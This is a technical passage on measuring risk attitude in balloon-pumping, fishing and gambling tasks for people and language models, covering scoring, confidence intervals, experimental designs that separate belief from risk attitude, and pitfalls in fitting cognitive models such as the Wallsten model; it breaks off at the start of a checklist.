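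An agent that never starts has a target of zero, a deviation of −64 and the same regret. Its zeros are choices, so they belong in the average, unlike missing replies. But they may reflect a wish to make the least effort rather than fear of losing. Three of Young and McCoy's participants ended up collecting every balloon after the same number of pumps, usually one, and the researchers took this as a sign that some players had that wish. A researcher can look for this motive in a language model's reasoning.

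Some agents switch between very different strategies. Suppose a language model calculates the best target of 64 in half its runs and makes a low guess of 10 in the others. Its average target is 37, which looks like ordinary human caution, but no run had a target near 37. A histogram of the targets would show the split, and a large standard deviation would hint at it.

People's average scores can hide differences in consistency too. In *Neural processes in antecedent anxiety modulate risk-taking behavior* (Nash, Leota and Tran, 2021), half of 97 people did an exercise designed to make them anxious about their economic future. Their adjusted mean was 9.2 pumps, compared with 9.5 for the others, but their pumping varied less, with a standard deviation of 42% of the average rather than 51%.

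Measures like this can mislead because bursts alone can make pump counts vary. On the 128-pump balloon, an agent that always aims for 64 pumps has recorded counts with a standard deviation of 42% of their average. It is better to measure the spread of the recovered targets.

### How certain is the score?

Balloons from the same session are not independent if the agent remembers earlier results. Dijkstra and colleagues estimated that children intended to turn over 1.6 fewer cards after a round that ended with a loss card. An early loss can therefore affect several later choices, so researchers should treat the whole session as the unit of evidence.

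*CogBench* gives each language model ten balloons of each type per session and runs ten sessions by default. The resulting 100 balloons of each type come from only ten independent sessions. If the correlation between targets in the same session is 0.5, averaging over those 100 balloons estimates the average target about as precisely as averaging over 18 independent ones.

A simple way to get a confidence interval is to resample whole sessions. The researcher draws as many sessions as there were originally, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from scratch. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. With only ten sessions, the interval will probably be too narrow, so running more sessions is better than making each one longer.

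Different wordings of the prompt create a similar problem. Running five wordings 20 times each gives a good estimate of the average for those five wordings. But for estimating how the agent would respond to wordings in general, the researcher effectively has only five observations.

### A scored record

Suppose an agent that knows the odds plays twelve 128-pump balloons step by step. It collects on six of them, after 30, 30, 30, 60, 60 and 90 pumps. The other six burst on pumps 9, 17, 26, 41, 55 and 72.

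| Pumps made | Balloons still intact | Collected here | Stopping chance | Share of all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 60 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The estimated average target is 60, so the signed deviation from the best stopping point of 64 is −4. The adjusted mean is 50, which would make the agent look 14 pumps too cautious. The average number of attempted pumps is 43.3, which would make it look about 21 pumps too cautious.

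The estimated regret is 4.8 points per balloon, or 15% of the best average. Almost all of it comes from the agent's inconsistency, since always aiming for 60 would lose only about 0.1 points.

If the balloons are independent, the standard formula for this method gives a standard error of about 8.7 pumps for the average target. The rough 95% confidence interval runs from 43 to 77, so the researcher can't tell from this record whether the agent tends to stop early or late. The estimate for high targets is particularly unreliable because it depends on the single balloon collected at 90. If that balloon had burst on pump 85, the researcher would know only that about a third of the targets were 85 or higher, and the estimated average could be anywhere from 58 to 73.

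## Designs that separate risk attitude from belief and learning

An agent that aims for 30 pumps on the 128-pump balloon could dislike risk, have a wrong belief about the odds, or have another of the reasons given earlier. To find out which, the researcher has to change the game in ways that would move the agent's target under one explanation but not another.

### Why one target fits many explanations

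An agent with risk attitude γ values a gain of *k* points at *k*^γ. If it believes that a balloon holds at most *N* pumps and that every burst point is equally likely, a target of *k* is worth

U(*k*) = *k*^γ × (*N* − *k*)/*N*.

One more pump raises the value of the prize by a fraction of about γ/*k* and lowers the chance of getting it by a fraction of about 1/(*N* − *k*). At the best target these are equal, so

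*k* = γ*N*/(1 + γ).

When γ is 1, the target is *N*/2. But many pairs of γ and *N* give the same target. Each row of this table gives a target of 30.

| Risk attitude (γ) | Believed maximum (*N*) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 180 |
| 0.31 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 90 |
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 |

An agent that stops at 30 could therefore be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Playing more balloons would give a more precise estimate of the target, but it wouldn't show which row is right. A statistical model fitted to the same choices can't show this either without further assumptions.

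The card task has this problem too. With one loss card, a gain of 30 points per safe card and a loss of 250, the best number of cards to turn over is 23. A player who knows the odds but gives losses double weight turns over 15. A player who weighs gains and losses equally but believes there are two loss cards turns over 14. Few players are consistent enough for a researcher to detect a difference of one card.

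Changing the settings can make these two players stop at different points. With four loss cards, a gain of 30 and a loss of 50, the best number of cards to turn over is 22. The player who gives losses double weight stops at 15, and the player who believes there are twice as many loss cards as the screen shows stops at 11.

### Six tests

Imagine four agents that all choose 30 pumps when the odds are hidden. The risk-averse agent has a γ of 0.31 and knows that *N* is 128. The misinformed agent is risk-neutral but firmly believes that *N* is 60. The learning agent is also risk-neutral and guesses 60, but will revise that. The miscalculating agent is risk-neutral and knows that *N* is 128, but gets the arithmetic wrong.

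| Test | Risk-averse | Misinformed | Learning | Miscalculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that *N* is 128 | Stays at 30 | Rises to 64 | Rises to 64 | Probably stays at 30 |
| State that *N* is 256 | Rises to 60 | Rises to 128 | Rises to 128 | Depends on the mistake |
| Ask for the chance of a burst by pump 30 | 23% | 50% | About 50% at first | 23% |
| Compare first and last balloons | No change | No change | Drifts towards 64 | No change unless it notices the mistake |
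| Show invented histories that imply different values of *N* | No change | Little change | Follows the evidence | No change |
| State the odds and ask for the best target before play | Answers 64, plays 30 | Answers and plays 64 | Answers and plays 64 | Answers wrongly, or answers 64 and plays it |

Comparing the targets an agent chooses with hidden and stated odds can measure both its belief and its risk attitude when both affect its choice. Suppose an agent chooses a target of 30 when the odds are hidden and 43 once it knows that *N* is 128. The second target implies a γ of about 0.5, and with that γ, the first implies that the agent believed the maximum was about 90. This assumes that the agent treats unknown odds like known ones. An agent that dislikes unknown odds would also raise its target when it learned them, even if its guess about *N* had been right.

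**Varying the maximum** separates agents that would all choose 30 if the maximum were always 90. An agent with a constant γ always chooses the same fraction of *N*. If its γ is 0.5, it chooses 15, 30 and 70 when the stated maximums are 44, 90 and 210. An agent that treats each burst as an extra loss of 30 points would choose 7, 30 and 90, and an agent that picks 30 out of habit would choose 30 each time.

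**Asking for burst probabilities** can reveal γ even when the researcher doesn't know what maximum the agent has in mind. If the agent thinks all burst points are equally likely, the chance of a burst by the time it reaches its own best target is γ/(1 + γ). An agent that reports a probability *p* therefore has a γ of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 23% implies a γ of about 0.3 and 50% implies a γ of 1.

That formula is wrong for an agent that treats every pump as equally risky, as people do in the best model in *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task*. A risk-neutral agent with this belief expects to burst 63% of its balloons, and the formula would give it a γ of 1.7. Asking the agent about several different numbers of pumps would reveal the error. The agent may also act on a different probability from the one it reports.

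**Comparing early and late balloons** works poorly when the agent sees only its own results. The misinformed agent collects at 30 every time and never sees a balloon grow past 60, so its target stays constant, like the risk-averse agent's. Showing the agent where its collected balloons would have burst fixes this. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the first five balloons would have lasted beyond 60 pumps, which would prove the misinformed agent's belief wrong.

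**Inventing histories** is much easier with a language model than with a person, because the experimenter can show the same model a different history in each of two separate conversations. The histories should match in everything except what they imply about the odds. For example, in both histories the player could have earned 120 points by stopping at 40 pumps on three of six balloons. The other three balloons burst on pumps 10, 20 and 30 in one history, and on pumps 70, 95 and 120 in the other.

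The maximum that best fits the evidence is 80 in the first history and 120 in the second. A risk-neutral agent that uses these estimates would choose 40 pumps after the first history and 60 after the second, and one with a γ of 0.5 would choose 27 and 40. An agent that reacts only to its score or to the number of bursts would choose the same target after both. If the prompt states the odds, neither history should matter, so a difference between the two targets would suggest that the agent distrusts the stated odds or reacts to past results for another reason.

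**Asking the agent for the best target** separates its risk attitude from poor arithmetic. The researcher should ask in a separate conversation first, then ask before play and see whether the target changes. The researcher can also do most of the arithmetic for the agent by offering a single choice between a 77% chance of 30 points and a 50% chance of 64, which are the prospects from targets of 30 and 64. A risk-averse agent should still take the first, while a risk-neutral agent whose only error was miscalculating the survival odds should take the second.

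### Why larger stakes do not reveal γ

It might seem natural to measure a dislike of risk by raising the stakes. If each pump is worth *r* points instead of one, a target of *k* is worth

(*rk*)^γ × (*N* − *k*)/*N* = *r*^γ × U(*k*).

The factor *r*^γ multiplies the value of every target equally, so changing *r*, the amount earned per pump, does not change which target is best. An agent with a γ of 0.31 chooses 30 pumps whether a pump is worth a cent or a thousand dollars. The researcher therefore learns nothing about γ by changing *r*.

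Changing the stakes can still rule out other explanations. When each pump earns one point, the risk-neutral agent described earlier, which counts the effort of each pump as a loss of a quarter of a point, stops at 55 pumps, and so does an agent with a γ of 0.75. The two also stop at almost the same pump for every other maximum, so varying *N* can't separate them. When each pump earns ten points, the effort matters much less, and the first agent stops at 63 while the second still stops at 55. Raising the stakes would also reduce the effect of a fixed dislike of bursts.

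An agent's target number of pumps can fall at higher stakes if it takes its existing wealth into account. For example, an agent that already has 100 points and values its total wealth at the square root of the number of points aims for 60 pumps when each pump is worth one point, but 47 when each is worth 100. The target falls because the prize is larger relative to the agent's existing wealth, even though its preferences haven't changed. This shift shows that a simple power utility for the round's gains is the wrong model for that agent.

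### Loss aversion and distorted probabilities

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes two other tendencies that can look like a low or high γ. One is loss aversion, in which a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. The other is giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

In the step-by-step format, a player may think of the points in the temporary bank as already theirs. Suppose the player gives losses θ times as much weight as gains. Before pump *i*, there are *N* − *i* ways to gain a point for every way to lose *i* − 1 points, so the player should pump while

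*N* − *i* > θ(*i* − 1).

This gives a target of about *N*/(1 + θ), the same as the power-utility target with a γ of 1/θ. A player who gives losses double weight therefore stops at 43 on the 128-pump balloon, just like a player with a γ of 0.5. Varying *N* doesn't distinguish the two players, because both always stop at a third of the maximum.

Distorted probabilities are just as hard to detect. Pleskac used a formula in which an agent treats a probability *p* as exp(−(−ln *p*)^α). An α of 1 means no distortion, and lower values mean more. With an α of 0.5, the agent treats a 1% chance as 12% and a 50% chance as 43%. If its γ is 1, it plans for 87 pumps in the advance format, about the same as an agent with undistorted probabilities and a γ of about 2.1, so the distortion looks like a taste for risk.

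Changing *N* can't separate α from γ either. The chance of surviving *k* pumps depends only on the fraction *k*/*N*, and so does the agent's distorted version of that chance. With power utility, the best fraction to stop at is therefore the same at every *N*, and many combinations of α and γ give the same fraction.

Comparing formats is more informative. A player who names a target before the round has won nothing to lose, so a burst means only a missed gain, and loss aversion should have no effect. Distorted probabilities also affect the choice differently, because the player weighs one moderate chance of surviving the whole plan instead of a long series of small chances of a burst.

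| Agent on the 128-pump balloon | Target in the advance format | Target in the step-by-step format |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, with a γ of 0.5 | 43 | 43 |
| Gives losses double weight | 64 | 43 |
| Distorts probabilities, with an α of 0.5 | 87 | 9 |

*The last agent is otherwise risk-neutral. In the step-by-step format, it treats the temporary bank as money it could lose.*

Accidental stops also lower targets in the step-by-step format, which weakens the format comparison. A researcher who finds a target of 64 when the agent chooses in advance and 43 when it chooses step by step should check how much the stopping points vary before concluding that the agent is loss-averse.

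### The Angling Risk Task

Pleskac built his fishing game, the Angling Risk Task, to vary what players know and how the hazard works. UBC Sauder's *Angling Risk Task (ART)* page describes it as a test of risk preferences. Each player fished four tournaments of 30 trips, so Pleskac could compare the same person's choices across tournaments. Players first practised in ponds they had stocked with anything from 1 to 360 fish, which taught them that an unseen pond could hold almost any number.

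The best target was about 64 casts in all four tournaments. The table shows the players' adjusted means.

| Pond | Number of fish visible | Number of fish hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep (rising hazard) | 39.0 | 31.6 | 7.4 |
| Release (constant hazard) | 32.2 | 28.1 | 4.1 |

People took more risk when they could see the fish, so missing information accounts for some of their early stopping. Even then, they stopped far short of 64 casts. Leaving out the failed trips lowers these scores, but probably not by enough to explain the whole shortfall. The rest could come from risk attitude or from poor arithmetic, since a player who can count 128 fish may still not know how to work out the best number of casts.

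Risk-neutral players would make about the same number of casts in both visible ponds, but the observed numbers were 39 in the keep pond and 32 in the release pond. With a γ of 0.5, the best targets are close to these, at 43 and 32. Players who gave losses double weight and decided cast by cast would also choose 43 and 32, so the pattern fits loss aversion equally well.

Pleskac showed that the two ponds together can identify both α and γ if the player has the same values in each, but that neither pond can do so alone. An agent with a γ of 0.6 and an α of 0.5 chooses the risk-neutral target of 64 in the keep pond, because its two departures from neutrality cancel out, but chooses about 93 in the release pond.

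Pleskac also argued that hidden odds make this kind of task a worse guide to real risk-taking. When players could see the fish, their scores correlated with the number of drug types they had tried at 0.38 (keep) and 0.32 (release). The correlations fell to 0.15 and 0.09 when the fish were hidden.

That result has not held up well. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, including one from Pleskac's 2008 article on the task. FORRT's atlas of replications lists that attempt as a failure in its entry *Decision making and learning while taking sequential risks*. The new team found no reliable difference between the visible and hidden conditions in how well scores tracked drug use. Stating the odds still removes one explanation for a low target, but it may not make the target a better predictor of behaviour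 elsewhere.

### Recording a model's risk estimate separately

Sun and colleagues (July 2026) applied the idea of asking for beliefs to six language models and 100 people. They wanted to tell a model that misreads danger from one that sees it and accepts it. In each of three tasks, the model or person rated the risk from 0 to 100 and also made a decision:

- **Drone navigation.** The player steered a drone across a grid with walls and an unseen wind.
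- **Clinical triage.** The player watched a simulated patient's vital signs and chose how urgently to treat them.
- **Investment.** The player divided money among three assets with low, medium and high volatility.

The researchers sorted the decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive. They then fitted a curve to each model's 100 trials per task, showing its expected decision at each risk rating. They used the curve's average height to measure risk attitude and its slope to measure how strongly the model responded to perceived risk.

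Five models kept the same order in all three tasks, from most cautious to most aggressive: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The order of the slopes changed from task to task. The models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people did.

The strongest evidence for a stable attitude is that all six models came in the same order in triage and investment. The evidence from the drone task is weaker, because its order matched the others perfectly only with Grok 4 left out. If the drone order had been random, there would still have been a 3.6% chance that removing one of the six models would leave the other five in the matching order.

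The drone task also measured belief and attitude less cleanly. The model rated the danger only after the flight, when it could see its collisions and remaining battery, so the rating may not match what it believed while steering. The caution score compared vertical moves with moves towards the goal. But the wind pushed the drone horizontally, which vertical moves can't correct, so the score may partly reflect how the model steered around walls.

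Another problem with a rating from 0 to 100 is that the numbers have no fixed meaning. Suppose two models have the same estimate of a danger and act the same way, but one rates it 40 and the other 60. The model that gives lower ratings will look more cautious because it takes stronger precautions at any given rating. Differences in how models use the scale could therefore produce a stable ranking by caution even if their attitudes to risk were identical. In a balloon task, the researcher can instead ask for a probability with a known correct answer, such as the 23% chance of a burst by pump 30, and check each model's answer against it.

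### Human-like bids without human-like reasons

Huang and colleagues tested risk attitude by changing the game instead of asking about beliefs. The median bid across their 28 models was $10 for the endless St. Petersburg game, but when the game stopped after 20 tosses, nearly all the models bid in line with its expected value of $21.

Under power utility, a single level of risk aversion can explain the first bid but can't easily explain both. An agent that values the endless game at $10 has a γ of about 0.78. It would value the shorter game at about $9.50, because it already gives little weight to the enormous prizes that the limit removes.

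The researchers tried three other changes at the same temperature of 0.7. When models had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price, 13 of the 28 followed the upper limit of $100 a play. When the prompt changed the player's wealth from $100 to $10,000, only five raised their bids moderately, as the researchers expected people to do. When the prompt gave the models the job of a farm-produce grader, a nurse or a computer manager, only six raised their bids in line with income.

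Telling the models to imagine being human raised the number of response patterns that the researchers classed as human-like from 13 to 27 out of 112 at a temperature of zero, but 73 patterns stayed in the same non-human class. These classes come from earlier research on people, since no human volunteers answered the same prompts. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the models' bids are inconsistent with each other than that people's bids would be consistent.

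In another version, the models had to calculate the expected value before bidding. In the endless game, 23 of the 28 still named a finite price, so knowing the mathematical answer didn't make most of them follow it. But in the repeated game at a temperature of 0.7, the calculation raised the number of models that followed the $100 limit from 13 to 22. A researcher who asks an agent for the best stopping point just before a balloon game could similarly change the behavior the game is meant to measure.

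The low bids in the endless game may also have a simpler cause, the examples in the prompt. Each basic prompt asked for a single number and gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples. The median bids matched two of these, at $10 with a temperature of 0.7 and $20 with a temperature of zero. Most models also had their reasoning mode switched off. With no finite expected value to report and little opportunity to reason, some may have picked a plausible number from the prompt. Repeating the game with different examples, or none, would show how much of the apparent caution came from the wording.

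## Fitting models of learning and risk attitude to the record

Researchers who have only an existing record and can't change the game can still try to estimate the agent's risk attitude. They build a model of how the agent learns and chooses, with γ as one of its unknown parameters, and find the parameter values that make the recorded choices most likely. This nearly always produces a value for γ, even if the agent doesn't learn or choose the way the model assumes.

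### The Wallsten model

Wallsten, Pleskac and Lejuez built the best-known model of this kind in *Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task*. Their player believes that every pump carries the same risk and learns the size of that risk from experience. The player picks a target before each balloon, then follows it imperfectly. Pleskac gives the formulas:

1. Before the first balloon, the player believes that a pump succeeds with probability *q* = *a*/*m*, as if they had already seen *m* pumps and *a* of them had succeeded. A larger *m* means a firmer belief.
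2. After each balloon, the player adds all its pumps to *m*, including one that caused a burst, and adds the successful pumps to *a*. The new *q* is again *a*/*m*.
3. The player sets a target of −γ/ln *q*, which is the value of *k* that maximises *k*^γ × *q*^*k*.
4. Before pump *i*, the player pumps with probability 1/(1 + exp(β(*i* − target))). This is close to 1 well below the target, exactly one half at the target, and close to 0 well above it. A higher β means more consistent choices.

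The four unknown numbers are γ, β and the starting values of *a* and *m*. For example, a player with a γ of 1 who starts with *a* = 98 and *m* = 100 has a first target of 49.5 pumps. If the player collects the first balloon at 49 pumps, *q* becomes 147/149 and the target rises to 74. If the second balloon then bursts on pump 30, *q* becomes 176/179 and the target falls to 59. The target is always close to γ times the number of pumps per burst, counting the imaginary pumps and bursts in the starting belief.

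The target in this model can be far above where the player usually stops, because the small chances of stopping before each pump add up. With a target of 50 and a β of 0.1, the player stops before completing 24 pumps about half the time, even if no balloon bursts. A γ from this model is therefore comparable with one calculated from an agent's average target only if β is high.

Wallsten and colleagues compared four versions of the model on data from 58 people. In two versions the player thinks the risk is constant, and in the other two the player correctly thinks it rises with each pump. In one version of each pair, the player sets a target in advance, and in the other the player weighs up every pump separately. All four versions fitted much better than a simple rule that moves a target up or down after each result. The two versions with constant risk fitted best. The researchers chose the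 one with a target because only its estimates correlated with the players' own reports of risky behaviour.

That choice weakens one of the main arguments for the model, that its γ correlates with real-world risk-taking, because the researchers had picked the version partly for showing such a correlation. Pleskac also worried that the constant-risk versions might fit better only because they were more flexible. When he fitted the models to his fishing game, where he could control whether the risk rose, he could correctly tell the two kinds of pond apart with only some of them.

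### The trade-off between belief and risk attitude

The target depends on both γ and *q*, so different pairs of values can give the same target. A player with a γ of 1 who thinks each pump has a 98% chance of success aims for about 50 pumps, as does a player with a γ of 0.5 who thinks the chance is 99%.

Learning can distinguish these two players, but only if their starting beliefs are weak. The table shows their targets on the first balloon and after both have seen the same 1,200 pumps with 12 bursts, which is about what 30 balloons provide at a target of 50.

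| Starting belief (*m*) | Player | First target | Target after 1,200 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (100 pumps) | γ = 1, *q* = 0.98 | 49.5 | 92.4 |
| Weak (100 pumps) | γ = 0.5, *q* = 0.99 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Firm (10,000 pumps) | γ = 1, *q* = 0.98 | 49.5 | 52.3 |
| Firm (10,000 pumps) | γ = 0.5, *q* = 0.99 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

The players end up more than 40 pumps apart when their beliefs are weak but less than three pumps apart when their beliefs are firm, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency in play. The model can therefore estimate γ only when the player visibly learns, and learns in the way the model assumes. This may be why Tisdall and colleagues got unreliable estimates from players who had learned little.

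Wichary and colleagues fitted a version of the Wallsten model to the rigged balloon game and found a higher γ after the unlucky start, which the trade-off may also explain. The effect was clear among younger players, but the estimate for older players was consistent with no difference. The researchers suggest that early bursts left players used to small rewards, so later rewards felt larger. But if the fit overestimated the unlucky players' pessimism, γ would also have to be higher to explain why they kept pumping.

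### Parameter recovery

Researchers test for this problem with a parameter recovery study. They simulate the choices of agents with known values of γ and the other parameters, then fit the model to those choices. If the estimates are close to the known values, the task design provides enough information to measure the parameters.

Don van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues did this in *Cognitive model decomposition of the BART* (2011) for a simpler version of the Wallsten model that keeps only γ and β. They recovered both parameters accurately with realistic numbers of players and balloons. They then fitted the model hierarchically to data from people who played the balloon task after drinking different amounts of alcohol. A hierarchical fit estimates everyone's parameters at once and pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group average.

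The reduced model avoids the trade-off because it does not estimate the player's belief. It is a sensible choice when the experimenter has stated the odds. If the odds are hidden, the researcher has to assume what the player believes, and any mistake in that assumption biases the estimate of γ.

Good recovery also doesn't show that real agents follow the model, because the simulated agents follow it by construction. One counterexample is an agent that knows the true odds of the 128-pump balloon and always aims for 64. In the full model, this constant target implies a firm starting belief, and then almost any γ fits with a suitable *q*. If the researcher instead sets *q* to the success rate in the agent's record, the fit gives a γ of about 0.67, which makes a risk-neutral agent look risk-averse.

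The size of this error depends on the agent's target. If the agent always aims for *t* pumps, the true γ is *t*/(128 − *t*), while the constant-risk model gives about *t*/(128 − *t*/2).

| Target | True γ | γ from the constant-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 96 | 3 | 1.2 |

The error is small at the low targets typical of people, but large for agents that play well or take too much risk. The researcher can avoid it by giving the balloon a constant hazard or by fitting the version of the model with rising risk, in which the target is γ*N*/(1 + γ), where *N* is the player's current estimate of the maximum.

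### Later alternatives

The exponential-weight mean-variance model, which Park and colleagues published in 2021, changes how the player learns and how the player values a pump. The player starts with a guess about the chance of a burst, and the weight on that guess shrinks exponentially with experience. The player then judges a pump by the average and variance (spread) of its possible payoffs, instead of by a power of the total gain.

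If a model penalizes variance, the best stopping point depends on the reward per pump, which it doesn't under power utility. On a balloon with a constant hazard of 1%, an agent that maximizes its average reward stops after 99 pumps. An agent that subtracts one hundredth of the variance from the average stops after 61 pumps when each pump earns one point, but after 27 when each earns ten. A researcher could therefore compare the two kinds of model by changing the reward per pump.

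In *The Scaled Target Learning Model*, Zhou, Myung and Pitt focus on how players learn from wins and losses over a session, which they say earlier models had struggled to describe. In their model, the player adjusts the target directly after each result, by an amount that depends on the player's sensitivity to wins and to losses. The player needs no belief about the odds, so the trade-off between *q* and γ disappears. But this also means a researcher can't tell whether a low target comes from dislike of risk or from a mistaken estimate of the danger. The model is therefore poor for measuring risk attitude, though it works well for studying how an agent reacts to results.

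Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a set of choices. Liu and colleagues applied it to their 23 students, describing each moment of the game with 11 features. These included the current number of pumps, how often the player had reached that number before, and whether any of the last three balloons had burst or been collected at that number. The method weighted the features so that an agent seeking the weighted total would tend to make the same choices as the players.

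Liu and colleagues split the players at the median into a bold group, which averaged 38.8 pumps, and a cautious group, which averaged 18.4. The current number of pumps had more weight in the bold group, and the last burst and the average end point had more in the cautious group. The researchers took this as support for the idea that people learn to be risk-averse. However, a past burst is also evidence about the odds, so treating it as part of the reward mixes what players believe with what they want, and a researcher needs to separate the two here. Liu and colleagues also say that 30 balloons are too few to fit a model to one person, so they fitted only the whole sample and the two groups.

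A regression can describe the record with fewer assumptions. Mata and colleagues predicted each pump count from the player's general level, the balloon's position in the session, whether that balloon burst, and whether the previous one had. Allowing their two genetic groups to react differently to a previous burst barely improved the fit. They concluded that the groups probably differed in sensitivity to reward instead, although ruling out one explanation doesn't establish the other. This regression can't estimate γ, but it is a useful baseline. If a model with γ predicts new choices no better than a regression does, there is little reason to believe what it implies about the agent's preferences.

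### What changes with a language model

Researchers can collect far more data from a language model than from a person. They can run the same session hundreds of times, or return to one point and repeat only that decision. This lets them measure the model's inconsistency directly instead of assuming a formula for it. The model also doesn't get tired, so fatigue can't explain falling targets, though the growing list of past results in the prompt might affect its answers.

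Many language models choose almost the same way every time, which makes β hard to estimate in the noisy-choice step. If a model always gives the same target, the best-fitting β is infinite, and the fitting program will return whatever upper limit the researcher set. The choices then give only a range for γ. A model that always chooses 45 in a 90-step game with stated odds has a γ between 0.98 and 1.02. One that always chooses 4 on an 8-pump balloon could have a γ anywhere from 0.78 to 1.29, so larger games give more precise estimates of γ.

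The Wallsten model assumes that a player's choices vary randomly around one target, so it would describe a language model that switches between strategies as a single inconsistent player. A hierarchical fit that treats language models from different companies as one population could also pull an unusual model's γ towards the average of models that work quite differently.

A language model may also not learn in small steps. It can reread the full list of results before every balloon and form a new theory each time, or decide halfway through that the maximum must be 128. A researcher can test this with invented histories. In the Wallsten model, only the total numbers of pumps and bursts matter. Consider these two histories of six balloons:

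- Three balloons burst on pumps 10, 20 and 30, and the player collected the other three at 40.
- Three balloons burst on pumps 40, 50 and 60, and the player collected the other three at 10.

Both histories contain 180 pumps and three bursts. A risk-neutral player who thinks the risk is constant, and has no strong starting belief, would aim for about 60 pumps after either history. A risk-neutral player who thinks all burst points up to some maximum are equally likely, and uses the maximum that fits best, would aim for 40 after the first and 30 after the second. The researcher can also shuffle the balloons, which would not change either player's target. A language model whose target depends on which balloon came last is therefore following some other rule.

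### A fit to language models that forage

Two studies have fitted models of learning and risk attitude to the behavior of language models. Both show how such fitting can go wrong, although neither used a pump-or-stop task.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, the language model Llama-3.3-70B chose one of nine locations in each round. Location *x* paid *x*² points, from 1 to 81, but a predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and the model lost 10 points if attacked. The model was given the payoffs but had to learn the chance of an attack. The task resembles the advance format because the model made a single choice per round, but the loss from an attack was the same at every location.

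The researchers fitted a learning rate, a measure of how far learning about one location spread to its neighbours, and a risk curvature, but kept the amount of noise in the choices fixed. The curvature was an exponent like γ, except that it applied to losses as well as gains. Without any personality instructions, 100 agents running on Llama had an average curvature of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for 764 people. The agents varied about half as much as the people.

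To create agents with different attitudes, the researchers wrote eight short personality descriptions and ran 50 agents with each. The fitted curvature rose steadily as the descriptions became bolder, so it clearly reflected how the agents behaved. But several results make it hard to interpret it as a measure of risk attitude alone.

In one description, the researchers told the agent that the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff, and that it should weigh gains and losses evenly. This nearly defines risk neutrality, which would be a curvature of 1, but the fitted value was 0.33. The researchers used this description for their "averse" agents. In the main experiment, these agents earned 7.7 points a round in the second half of the solo phase, against 14.7 for the "risky" agents, so they were too cautious for the goal they had been given. The low curvature doesn't show whether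 they ignored the goal, overestimated the danger or miscalculated.

The fitted learning rate also changed, although nothing in the personality descriptions was about learning. It was 0.89 for agents with no strong intention either way, 0.45 for bolder ones and 0.12 for the boldest. Bold agents visit different locations and see different evidence, which could change how they learn. The fitted rate may also reflect choices that came from the personality description rather than from learning.

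All 100 agents with the two most cautious descriptions stayed at location 1 in every round, and their fitted curvature, learning rate and spread were all exactly zero. The fitted model starts with the belief that location 1 is completely safe. As long as no attack happens there, that belief doesn't change, and every learning rate predicts the same choices. The agents' choices are therefore almost no evidence of whether they can learn, and the zeros may simply be the values where the computer's search began.

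Many other estimates were at the limits of the range the researchers searched. In the main experiment, estimated curvature was at its upper limit of 1.5 for 29% of agents and 5% of people, and the estimated learning rate was at its upper limit for 32% of agents and 21% of people. Averages that include these estimates depend partly on where the researchers set the limits.

The fixed noise level may have contributed to this. Under the formula, if a location's value is below the best one's by 5% of the study's worst-to-best scale, the agent should choose it 78% as often as the best one. A language model that nearly always picks the same location doesn't behave this way, so the search will favour values of the other numbers that make that location stand out more, even if they describe the agent's attitude less well.

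### Fits to language models in gambling tasks

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* fitted models to the choices of five language models from 2024 and early 2025 and of 120 people in each task. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws from four decks for 80 rounds and has to learn which ones pay best. The model for this task had four parameters: a "learning rate", sensitivity to the size of outcomes, loss aversion and consistency of choice. All five language models scored higher than people on the learning rate, sensitivity and consistency, and four scored higher on loss aversion.

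The name "learning rate" is misleading here because a higher rate means that old results keep more of their influence. After each round, the formula multiplies the old value of every deck by this rate, then adds the new result to the value of the deck just drawn from. After ten rounds, a result still has 35% of its original weight at a rate of 0.9, but only 0.1% at a rate of 0.5. The language models had every past result in their prompts, so it would be surprising if they forgot as much as people did.

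The three parameters that were higher in all the language models can also substitute for each other in the fit. Raising any of them widens the gap in value between a good deck and a bad one relative to the noise, so the fitted agent chooses the good deck more reliably. For example, raising the sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the value of a 100-point gain from 10 to about 16. An agent could therefore get higher estimates on all three just because it chose more consistently than people did.

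The Cambridge Gambling Task is closer to a test of risk attitude because the player knows the odds. Each of ten boxes is red or blue, and one hides a coin. The player guesses the colour of that box and bets between 5% and 95% of their points on the guess. The language models nearly always correctly picked the more common colour. However, in the fit, all five distorted probabilities more than people did, as if likely events were even more likely than they are.

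This finding probably comes from the formula, which uses one number for both the chance that the player picks a colour and the player's estimate of that colour's chance of winning. With six red boxes and four blue ones, a sensible player picks red every time. If a language model picks red 99% of the time, the formula puts its estimate of red's chance of winning at 99%, even if its actual estimate is the correct 60%.

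The measure of risk aversion in this task is limited in a similar way. The formula multiplies the points left after a loss by a number ρ and then takes a logarithm, so once ρ is large, raising it adds nearly the same amount to the value of every bet. For a player with 100 points and a 90% chance of winning, the best of the five available bets is 75% whether ρ is 1 or 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro typically bet less than 30%. Risk aversion in this formula can't explain bets that low at good odds, so something else in the fit has to account for part of the caution.

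The study reports that all its estimates converged, with a statistic called R-hat below 1.01. R-hat compares separate runs of the fitting program, and values this low mean the runs gave similar estimates. The runs could do so even if the formula were wrong or an estimate were mislabeled.

### A checklist for a fitted γ

Before describing a fitted γ as an agent's attitude to risk, a researcher should make these checks:

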